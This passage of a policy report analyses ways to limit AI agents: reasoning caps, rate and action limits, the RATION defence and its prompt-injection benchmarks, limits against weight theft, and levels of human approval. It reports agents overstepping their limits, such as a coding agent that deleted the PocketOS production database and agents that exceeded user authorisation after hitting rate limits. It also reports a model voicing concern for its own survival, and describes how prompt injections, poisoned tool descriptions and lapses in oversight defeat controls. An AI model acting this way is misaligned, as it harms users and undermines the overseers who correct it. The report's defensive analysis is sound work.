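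METR's experience also suggests that extra spending sometimes stops helping. For its early time-horizon estimates, METR gave models enough tokens for their success rates to level off. METR (2026) notes that this method doesn't work if the score never levels off, and discusses fixing a score and measuring the cost of reaching it instead. In a separate test, METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each on speeding up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that people had already improved many times. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. METR estimated, very roughly, that each 1% of extra speed achieved by people had cost $2,500 in working time.

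Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why spending per task can rise: models now attempt larger tasks, and they may also spend more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Higher spending therefore does not always mean that a model is less efficient. A cap on tokens per task limits both kinds of spending, so it would stop a week of harmless programming sooner than a short but damaging attack.

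### More reasoning can make a model safer or less safe

Limiting the computing power a language model uses to reason can make it easier to attack, because reasoning also helps it resist attacks. A speed limiter would similarly be much less useful if it made cars easier to hijack.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of tests, the models solved arithmetic problems while an attacker who controlled part of the text tried to make them answer 42, or the right answer plus one. In another, the models looked up facts on web pages that contained hidden instructions to output "COMPROMISED". As the models reasoned for longer, the attack success rate usually fell, often to nearly zero. The researchers hadn't trained the models against these attacks.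 A provider that capped reasoning to make an agent less capable could therefore make it more vulnerable to prompt injection.

The benefit depended on having a clear rule. When attackers asked for help with wrongdoing, they often found a wording that left it unclear whether an answer would break the rules, and extra reasoning did not reliably stop them. In some other tests, the first small increases in reasoning made attacks more successful, possibly because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

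Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the attacker could see the reasoning as well as the final answer, more reasoning made the models consistently less robust. One likely cause is that a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to write something harmful, even if it leaves it out of the answer. Providers may therefore have grounds to allow less reasoning when they display it than when they hide it.

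The effect of extra inference compute also depends on the model's earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) presents experiments in which extra compute added more robustness to models that were already robust. Training on examples of attacks increased this benefit, and model size did not explain it.

Longer reasoning can also cause mistakes without any attacker. Gema and colleagues asked models trivial questions whose answer was always two, such as how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, and added irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning but only 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when a question contained five distractions, while OpenAI's o3 was steadier.

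The evidence for the DeepSeek figure is weaker. The researchers let the model reason freely five times on each question and ranked the answers by length. Long answers may be less accurate because the model was already struggling, in which case a cap would not help. The Opus result is better supported because it also appeared when the researchers set the reasoning budget. On logic puzzles, longer answers were less accurate for most models when they reasoned freely, but several models improved when the researchers asked for more reasoning. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

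Gema and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own survival when it reasoned for longer. The model was answering questions about its preferences, so the finding shows a change in what it wrote, not in what it did. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently. Even so, a cap on reasoning fails one of the basic tests of a control parameter, because lowering the cap sometimes increases harm.

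### Laws that count only training

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and the UK's voluntary approach attaches a duty to inference compute. The EU count includes the operations used to generate training text, but not those a model uses to answer customers. As an illustration, the paper suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ when it can make many attempts. The second model would be below both the EU and the American thresholds.

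Developers also have a commercial reason to move in this direction. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses a single computing budget for training a model and for the repeated attempts it later makes at a task. A combined budget favours training a smaller model on more text than usual, because each attempt then uses less computing power.

A threshold on inference compute would be difficult to set in the same way. A company trains a model once, so a regulator can add up the compute used. The same model then serves millions of people, and its total inference compute mostly reflects how popular it is. A threshold would also be difficult to set because, according to *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025), no general law yet relates inference compute to performance across the different methods of using it.

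### A limit on running speed

Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, proposed a cap on how many operations per second a neural network may use when it runs, for example 10¹⁶, alongside a cap on its training. People can't supervise a system that thinks far faster than they do, so he wanted the most powerful and general models to run at roughly human speed. Chips in large clusters would need regular permission from a remote custodian to keep running, much like the licensed chips that Ansari describes.

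Aguirre based the number partly on leaked information about GPT-4, which put its cost at 560 trillion operations per token. At that rate, his limit would allow about 18 tokens a second, and he considers about 7 enough to keep up with human thought. But the leaked figure is probably far too high. At two operations per active parameter, it implies 280 trillion active parameters, almost 700 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B has. Under the same limit, Llama could produce about 12,000 tokens a second, and DeepSeek-V3 about 135,000. A single chain of reasoning couldn't run that fast, because each token depends on the one before it, but thousands of copies running in parallel could share the permitted computing power.

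Aguirre's later version, on the website Keep the Future Human, raises the example limit to 10²⁰ operations a second. At that limit, Llama could write about 120 million tokens a second, the same output as 18 million copies working at human speed. This might restrain a huge automated workforce, but it wouldn't stop a hacking attempt of 50 million tokens, which would need less than half a second of computing at the limit.

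Aguirre also mentions enforcing the idea differently, with a minimum time between successive computations. This suits his purpose better because it would slow each chain of reasoning however little computation the model needed. But it would apply only above a certain amount of computation, which would exempt small models, and it wouldn't prevent anyone from running many slow copies at once.

He acknowledges that better algorithms might eventually make a compute limit useless. Faster hardware could bring home computers under a rule meant for data centres. A top consumer graphics card in 2023 was about thirty times too slow to perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, but he expected such cards to reach that speed in about a decade. He also warns that several permitted networks, if connected well, might together exceed human abilities.

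### A tax on the most capable models

Calero's deployment tax is aimed at unemployment. He rejects a flat tax on every token because it would also fall on weaker systems that help people do their work. His tax would start at a certain level of capability and rise from there, because he assumes that more capable systems are more likely to replace workers. If the amount of AI use mattered more than its capability, he would switch to a flat rate, and if AI didn't replace workers, he would have no tax.

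The tax would make use more expensive without capping any quantity, so a customer who gains enough would still pay. The LessWrong post *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting ...* (2026) estimates that leading models complete tasks at the edge of their ability, where they succeed half the time, for about 3% of what a person would cost. Allowing for the failed attempts doubles that to 6%, so a tax would have to raise the price about seventeenfold before a human worker became cheaper. A lower rate would still deter some customers whose savings are small, but it wouldn't deter a criminal who expects to earn far more than the $85 a long hacking run costs.

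Calero accepts that capability is hard to measure for tax purposes and that operations per query are a poor substitute. In AISI's results, the same models had a horizon of 2 hours or 14 hours depending on the token budget, so the tax authority would have to fix a budget for its tests, and companies would argue for a small one.

Open-weight models limit how high the tax could go, as Calero also points out, because businesses would switch to models they can run themselves. Switching can already save them money. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. In AISI's hacking tests, the best open models were four to seven months behind the closed ones, so a company that switched to avoid the tax would give up less than a year of progress.

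## Limits on how fast and how much an agent may act

A token budget limits how much work an agent can do before it acts, but even a short run is enough to send money to the wrong account. Operators can also limit the actions themselves, as banks do when they cap cash withdrawals. Under certain conditions, operators can then use simple multiplication to calculate the most harm an agent can do without knowing how capable the model is, which is an advantage over limits on computing power.

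### Calculating the worst case

Suppose an agent can take only so many actions an hour, no single action can do more than a known amount of harm, and someone will stop the agent within a known time. Then:

maximum harm = actions per hour × largest harm per action × hours until someone stops the agent

An agent that may make 10 transfers an hour, of at most $200 each, and runs for three hours before its owner stops it can lose at most:

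10 × $200 × 3 = $6,000

The maximum is the same whether the agent has misread its task or is obeying a prompt injection, and halving any of the three factors halves it. Unlike Nilsson's power model, which predicts an average, this maximum holds for every run that meets its conditions.

The conditions are easy to break. One is that the limit counts actions correctly. If the counter resets at the start of each clock hour, an agent that runs for three hours, from 9:59 to 12:59, gets four allowances and can lose $8,000. Counting the transfers in the previous 60 minutes avoids this.

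Another condition is that the harms add up. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to restart a service. One restart does little damage, but repeated restarts can keep the service unavailable, which is worse than the sum of the harms each restart would do on its own.

The bound also depends on someone stopping the agent. If nobody checks for a week, the agent in the example can lose $336,000. A cap on the total number of transfers limits the loss even if nobody stops it. With a cap of 30, the agent can lose at most $6,000, however long it runs.

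A rate limit bounds total harm only if the harm from each action is also bounded. That harm can depend on the model's capability. A $200 transfer costs $200 whichever model makes it, but a more capable model may be able to do more damage with one computer command. An agent that can run commands could also write a program that sends 10,000 emails and start it with one tool call, which a limit on tool calls would count as one action.

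### A database deleted in one request

An AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments, in a single action, so a limit of one action an hour would not have prevented the loss. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026 and reports that it took nine seconds. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent deleted the live database and its attached backups with one request to Railway, the company that hosted them.

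In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation. The agent found an access key on the user's computer that worked for everything in the account, although Railway also offers narrower keys. Nobody had asked the agent to delete a database, but it treated the deletion as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. It sent the request through Railway's application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to Railway. Deletions through the API took effect immediately, whereas Railway's website would have waited 48 hours, during which the user could have cancelled the deletion.

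OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway has since recovered the data, so the main harm was the outage. It now also applies the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to backups.

The delay reduces the harm each deletion does if someone notices within 48 hours, though it doesn't reduce the number of deletions an agent can request. It also causes little inconvenience, because people rarely need to delete a database immediately. But an operator can't do the same for every action. A delay would make an agent that answers customers' emails much less useful, and nobody can take back an email once it has gone.

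### Knight Capital and checks before each trade

Knight Capital, an American broker, had the opposite kind of accident in 2012, when its software made millions of small trades that added up to an enormous loss. No AI agent was involved, but the case shows how limits on a fast automated system can fail. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. It describes an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

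Power Peg, an old function in the router, originally had a total cap. It counted the shares bought or sold for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the company moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of the eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, that server ran Power Peg without a working counter and kept sending orders to the market for customer orders that were already complete.

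The server was handling only 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million. Dividing the loss by the number of trades gives an average of about $115 each. With averages in place of maximums, the harm formula gives:

5.3 million trades an hour × $115 × 0.75 hours ≈ $460 million

Knight had limits that might have reduced this loss, but they did not stop the orders. The account that collected unexplained trades had a $2 million position limit, but this limit was not connected to the router. Staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring screen that fell behind when trading was heavy and did not display the limits or send alerts. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

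Knight's staff made the problem worse when they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. The company had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

By the end, Knight had positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. If these built up evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working automatic limit of $2 million would have stopped the router within the first second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and the same percentage loss on $2 million would have been roughly $140,000.

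The law already required such a limit under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. Brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block orders above preset limits on credit or capital, for each customer and for the whole firm. They must also block duplicate orders and orders with clearly wrong prices or sizes. The rule calls the financial limits "thresholds", but they work as caps.

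Knight's compliance department had reviewed the company's controls and concluded that they met the rule. The department mostly checked that existing controls worked, and did not assess what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The SEC wanted an automatic check at the last point before an order reached the market. For an AI agent, the equivalent point is between the model and its tools. But software can check a stock order against a financial cap because every order states a quantity and usually a price limit, whereas a computer command has no such figure.

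### Limits based on similar tasks

Choosing the right limit for an agent is also hard, because it depends on the task. Thirty emails are normal for an agent sending out invitations but suspicious for one booking a flight. Du and colleagues, at the AI company Perplexity and two American universities, built RATION, a system that sets different limits for each task. The underlying idea comes from a 2004 proposal by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, that decisions about access to information should take account of measured risk.

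Before a task begins, a language model reads the user's request and turns any stated conditions into explicit limits. There are three kinds:

- **Permitted values**, such as a single address to which the agent may send email
- **A maximum for each action**, such as $200 per transfer
- **A maximum for the whole task**, such as three emails.

The language model also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. RATION uses records of earlier runs in that category, made without any attack, to set further limits. The agent may use only the tools that appear in those runs. RATION also sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, write actions (those that change stored data or contact an outside party), and tokens. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of the earlier runs.

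An ordinary program checks each of the agent's tool calls before it goes through. The program blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would exceed a threshold, the program holds it and tells the agent to reread the user's request and decide whether the action is necessary. RATION then multiplies that threshold by 1.5.

These thresholds don't cap anything, because an agent can propose the same action again. If the threshold starts at 20 tool calls, four interventions raise it to about 101. A firm cap at the 95th percentile would interrupt roughly one normal run in 20 for each quantity, which is a good reason to use a warning instead. But with a warning, the harm bound applies only to the explicit limits.

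Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks in which attackers planted prompt injections. One set, DTap, covers 14 areas of work, such as finance and medicine, and its attacks come from an AI agent that searches for weaknesses. The researchers used GPT-5.4 on DTap and the older GPT-4.1 on the other three sets.

| Benchmark | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: RATION | Tasks completed under attack: no defence | Tasks completed under attack: RATION |
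|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

RATION preserved most of the agents' useful work. A stricter defence that fixed a small set of tools at the start reduced attack success on DTap further, to 11.2%, but agents under attack then completed only 27.3% of their tasks. Without attacks, agents using RATION completed about as many tasks as agents with no defence. On AgentDyn they completed 63.3%, compared with 68.3% for agents with no defence, although the margin of error was about 12 percentage points.

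The DTap result is the most relevant to newer models. With no defence, GPT-5.4 resisted every attack on AgentDyn and nearly every attack on AgentDojo, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 to have an effect to measure. The near-zero rates on those two benchmarks show that outside limits can protect a weak model, but they are little evidence of how much the limits add to a strong one.

### Which of RATION's limits do the work

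The researchers also switched on RATION's limits one group at a time, for AgentDyn and for the telecom tasks in DTap. Each row in this table adds a group to those above it.

| Limits in use | Attack success, DTap telecom | Attack success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Explicit limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Explicit limits on the whole task | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| List of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
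| Thresholds from earlier runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The explicit limits on single actions made the biggest difference on both benchmarks. These limits include both maximum amounts and permitted values, and the test doesn't separate the two. Permitted values may explain much of the effect, because they can stop an agent from sending even one email to an attacker. In that case, the protection comes from limiting where the agent sends things, not how many it sends.

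The explicit totals and the thresholds, which both limit activity added up over a task, together accounted for about 7% of the improvement on the telecom tasks and 34% on AgentDyn. These shares depend partly on the order in which the groups were tested, since each group could stop only the attacks that earlier groups had missed. The thresholds also reduced the share of AgentDyn tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%.

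Changing the thresholds made little difference to attack success, and tightening them did not steadily reduce it. With thresholds set at the 80th percentile, the 95th percentile and the highest value in the earlier runs, attack success stayed between 1.0% and 1.4% on AgentDyn and between 6.4% and 6.8% on the telecom tasks.

RATION worked much better on some kinds of tasks than on others. On DTap's customer-service tasks, attack success fell from 40.6% to 4.0%. On medical tasks it fell only from 48.5% to 39.4%, and for the other four models tested it was still between 33% and 45%. On coding tasks it fell from 69.7% to 35.3%. The results probably differ because some attacks don't need unusual actions. The medical tasks include choosing a diagnosis, where the harm can be a wrong answer. Coding agents often use general-purpose commands, which give the monitor less to check.

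In one attack, every action the agent took was within its limits, but its answer was wrong. A user asked how much they owed on an internet bill. The agent looked up the correct customer and received the correct amount, $75.89, but it reported $80 because the attacker had added a false billing rule to the description of the lookup tool.

That attack came from a harder test in which attackers knew how RATION worked and could try up to 200 times per task. Their success rate on the telecom tasks rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. The two methods that learned from repeated attempts succeeded only when they had altered tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run, the success rate fell to 1.2%.

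RATION also depends on good records of normal behaviour. When the researchers replaced real requests with model-generated ones, security hardly changed, but on ASB the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80% to 48%. An organisation that has just started using agents would have few real records.

### Rate limits and multiple accounts

Model providers also limit speed through API rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send, or how many tokens they may use, in a minute. If a customer exceeds the limit, the provider returns an error and the customer's software has to wait before trying again.

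Such a limit slows the model but not necessarily its actions. One answer from the model can contain a program that makes thousands of requests to other companies' systems. To limit those requests, someone has to count them where they leave the agent's computer or where they arrive.

Customers can also avoid a rate limit by opening more accounts. The limit on total harm is then the limit for one account multiplied by the number of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude and train their own models on its answers.

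This averages about 670 exchanges per account. An account sending one request a minute would reach that number in 11 hours, so a per-account limit strict enough to stop the campaign would also have blocked many ordinary customers. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the training requests with unrelated traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

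Anthropic therefore looks for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods and matching patterns of activity. It has also tightened identity checks for the education, security-research and startup programmes that fraudsters most often exploited. The market access rule similarly requires brokers to add up each customer's orders, but a broker usually knows who its customers are, whereas an AI provider has to work out which accounts belong together. The figures come from Anthropic, which uses them in the same post to argue for controls on chip exports.

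Commercial pressure also discourages low limits. Anthropic has advertised higher usage limits alongside a deal for more computing capacity from SpaceX. A provider that sets its limits by how many chips it has will raise them when it gets more chips, even if the risk from each customer stays the same.

Reaching a rate limit can cause unsafe behaviour. Du and colleagues gave an agent 18 web tasks in which the website refused requests because there had been too many. In two of them, the agent went beyond what the user had authorised while looking for another way to finish the job. It did the same in 10 of 12 tasks in which a requested page was missing. RATION prevented all of these cases, but the samples were small. Even if the true rate of unsafe runs were about one in four, 12 runs could all be safe by chance. Anyone who adds a rate limit to an agent should test what the agent does when it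 reaches the limit.

### Spending caps

A spending cap limits what a customer pays for an agent's work, for example in a day. It protects against what *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) calls "Denial of Cash", in which an attacker makes an agent run up a large bill. The attacker might trap the agent in a loop, make it write extremely long answers or have it retrieve far more documents than it needs. The cap has to stop the agent automatically. If it only sent an email warning, the bill would keep growing until someone read the email, as Knight's losses did.

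Spending is a poor measure of the harm an agent does to others. The request that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, would have cost almost nothing. At the prices AISI paid in its hacking tests, a $100 cap would allow one run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 or 84 such runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same cap allows more work as prices fall.

A cap on an agent's spending works much better. An agent whose only access to money is a prepaid card with $500 on it can't spend more than $500. The card issuer enforces the limit outside the agent's computer, so it still holds if an attacker takes over the agent. The cap does not prevent other kinds of harm, such as a leak of the user's files.

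### Slowing the theft of model weights

A rate limit can also help protect an AI model from theft. The weights of a large model fill a very large file, so limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold it makes the model slow to steal. Copying two terabytes (2 million megabytes) takes about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second, but less than six hours at 100 megabytes a second.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on outgoing data, which the company calls "egress bandwidth controls". Its security systems monitor for unusually heavy traffic and can block it. These limits are part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections against misuse and theft that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 includes more than 100 security controls, mainly against criminals and other attackers who don't work for a government.

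In May 2025, Anthropic described these controls as preliminary. It expected to eventually set the limits so low that even an attacker who had broken into many of its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. A limit can serve this purpose without making theft impossible, as long as copying the weights takes longer than detecting the attempt.

This limit has an advantage over a cap on bank transfers. A thief who makes half the permitted transfers keeps half the money, but half of a model's weights is close to useless, so stopping the copying even near the end prevents most of the harm.

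Attackers can shorten the time by making the file smaller. Weights usually take two bytes each, so a two-terabyte file holds about a trillion of them. Storing each weight in half a byte makes the model slightly worse but cuts the file to 500 gigabytes, which takes about six days to copy at 1 megabyte a second. Smaller models are also quicker to steal. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, would take about nine days at two bytes per weight. If there are several routes out of the data centre, the limit has to cover their combined traffic. It doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building.

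The limit interferes little with normal business because text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabyte a second allows 250,000 tokens a second. For the same reason, the limit can't stop competitors from training on a model's answers. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted contained 10,000 bytes of text, they would total 160 gigabytes, which would take less than two days to send at 1 megabyte a second.

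## Autonomy levels and human approval

An autonomy level determines when a person gets involved in an agent's work, whereas a rate limit gives that person time to stop the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. It names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A deployer can reduce risk by choosing a role with more human involvement, but only if the person carries out that role.

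### Five roles for the user

Suppose a clerk and an AI agent at a company have to handle a $4,000 invoice on which a fraudster has replaced the supplier's bank details.

| Clerk's role | How the invoice gets paid | Clerk's chance to catch the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The clerk decides each step and makes the payment. The agent helps on request, for example by finding the original order. | The clerk enters the bank details personally. |
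| Collaborator | The two agree on a plan and divide the work. The agent checks the invoice against the order while the clerk checks the supplier. | The clerk can see and edit the agent's work, or take over. |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for advice, such as which budget to charge. | The clerk can comment or pause the agent, but may not be able to take over. |
| Approver | The agent prepares the payment and asks for a yes or no. | The clerk sees one prompt, which may or may not show that the account is new. |
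| Observer | The agent pays the invoice. | The clerk can read the log afterwards, and can shut the agent down. |

Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver role for tasks with many small decisions. They think the risks of an agent with only an observer may outweigh the benefits in most cases. Such an agent might be justified in a sealed test environment, or where the material is so complex that a person would add errors.

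The user in this scheme can also be another AI agent, so an agent at the approver level might have no human checking its work.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak agent can work unattended on a simple task. Autonomy is also separate from the tools an agent can use. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could work without supervision and do little damage.

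Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its coding agent, give this view some support. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted work stretches grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump with each release. The typical stretch remained about 45 seconds. But the number of users was also growing quickly, so the figures reflect both changes in people's habits and changes in who was using the product.

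Developers use autonomy as a control parameter. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers of AI agents at IBM and found that they often reduced risk by restricting an agent's autonomy or giving it simpler goals. This made the agents less useful. The developers typically wrote an agent's rules into its prompt, and eight worried that the agent would break them. One said the constraints were "not really constraints". Unlike a speed limiter, which works whether or not the driver cooperates, a rule in a prompt works only if the model follows it.

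*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates so that outsiders can check the autonomy level a developer has chosen for an agent. A certificate would cap the level at which the agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit the agent along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher. An independent body, such as AISI or METR, would test the agent before issuing the certificate. If the developer later added a tool that could change a database, for example, it would have to renew the certificate.

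In the proposed test, called an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it succeeds often enough, the evaluator places it at the observer level. Otherwise, a person gives it approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds, and the evaluator bases its level on the help it needed.

This test partly measures capability, which the authors wanted to keep separate from autonomy. An unreliable agent that pays fraudulent invoices without asking anyone would fail when working alone, so it might get a low autonomy grade for needing a lot of help. But once a company installed it, nothing would stop it from acting alone. A certificate would also need a test of whether the agent can carry out an action when the user refuses or doesn't answer.

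### The driving levels

The best-known autonomy scale is for vehicles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard first issued in 2014, has six levels.

| SAE level | Name | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drive, with help on either speed or steering |
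| 2 | Partial driving automation | Watch the road and be ready to take over, while the car controls speed and steering |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Take over when the system requests it |
| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing, as long as the car stays within set conditions, such as a particular area |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing, wherever a person could drive |

The numbers on the two scales don't correspond. An agent at Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale still needs approval for important actions, while a car at SAE Level 4 needs no one to supervise its driving.

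Both scales describe the role a person is supposed to have. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that adjusts the car's speed to the traffic. That person is still the driver, despite neglecting the role. Similarly, a clerk who approves every payment without reading it still counts as an approver, although the company is no better protected than if the clerk were an observer.

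### Whether risk rises with the level

Partial automation makes drivers less attentive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, studied this effect in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. It found that people using adaptive cruise control alone were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel than when driving manually, but people using Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also steers, were more likely to do so.

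IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two further month-long experiments. In one, 29 volunteers driving a Volvo with Pilot Assist ate, groomed themselves or used their phones more often when the system was on. One group was distracted more than 30% of the time.

In the other, 14 people drove a Tesla whose Autopilot system reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate at which these reminders escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to satisfy the sensor by nudging the wheel, and they looked away from the road more often around the time of each reminder, so the drop in escalations did not mean they had become more attentive.

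Such inattention can be fatal. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two crashes from 2024 that killed three people in total. Ford cars using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked. BlueCruise used a camera to check where drivers were looking, but a brief glance at the road was enough to reset its timer. In one of the crashes, the driver was also impaired and was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. NTSB (2026) noted that drivers could set the car's speed control up to 20 mph above the limit.

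These cases don't show that Level 2 cars crash more often. The NTSB report cites an IIHS study that compared Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. The Level 2 systems did not lower crash rates, so they appear to add convenience but not safety.

Driverless taxis have a much better record. Waymo, which runs taxis at SAE Level 4, analysed 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less common.

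Waymo produced these figures itself, from crash reports that it must file with the US government. The human figure comes from police records for passenger vehicles in the same cities. Waymo adjusted it to reflect the areas where its taxis drive most, and excluded freeways. It also assumed that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police. Without that assumption, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would shrink to about 74%.

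Risk therefore doesn't rise steadily with the driving level. But the comparison doesn't show that a higher level is safer in itself, because Waymo's cars have much better sensors and software than an ordinary Level 2 car and operate only in chosen areas. The danger at Level 2 comes from relying on a person to notice rare failures in a system that usually works. A person who approves an AI agent's actions has a similar job.

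### What people approve

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them.

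Other figures suggest that many users find the prompts tiresome. About a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work, so they did engage with larger decisions. Some of those rejections were probably about preferences rather than safety.

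To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

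Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The human reviewers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped to only 89.6%.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. But the decline over a session resembles what IIHS, which doesn't sell cars, found among drivers.

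In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the checking model usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history.

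Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task.

### How routine weakens approval

Suppose a reviewer has time to read 20 prompts a day carefully and catches 90% of the dangerous actions among them. If there are more than 20 prompts, the reviewer picks 20 at random and approves the others without reading them. With n prompts a day, the chance of catching any particular dangerous action is:

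0.9 × 20 ÷ n

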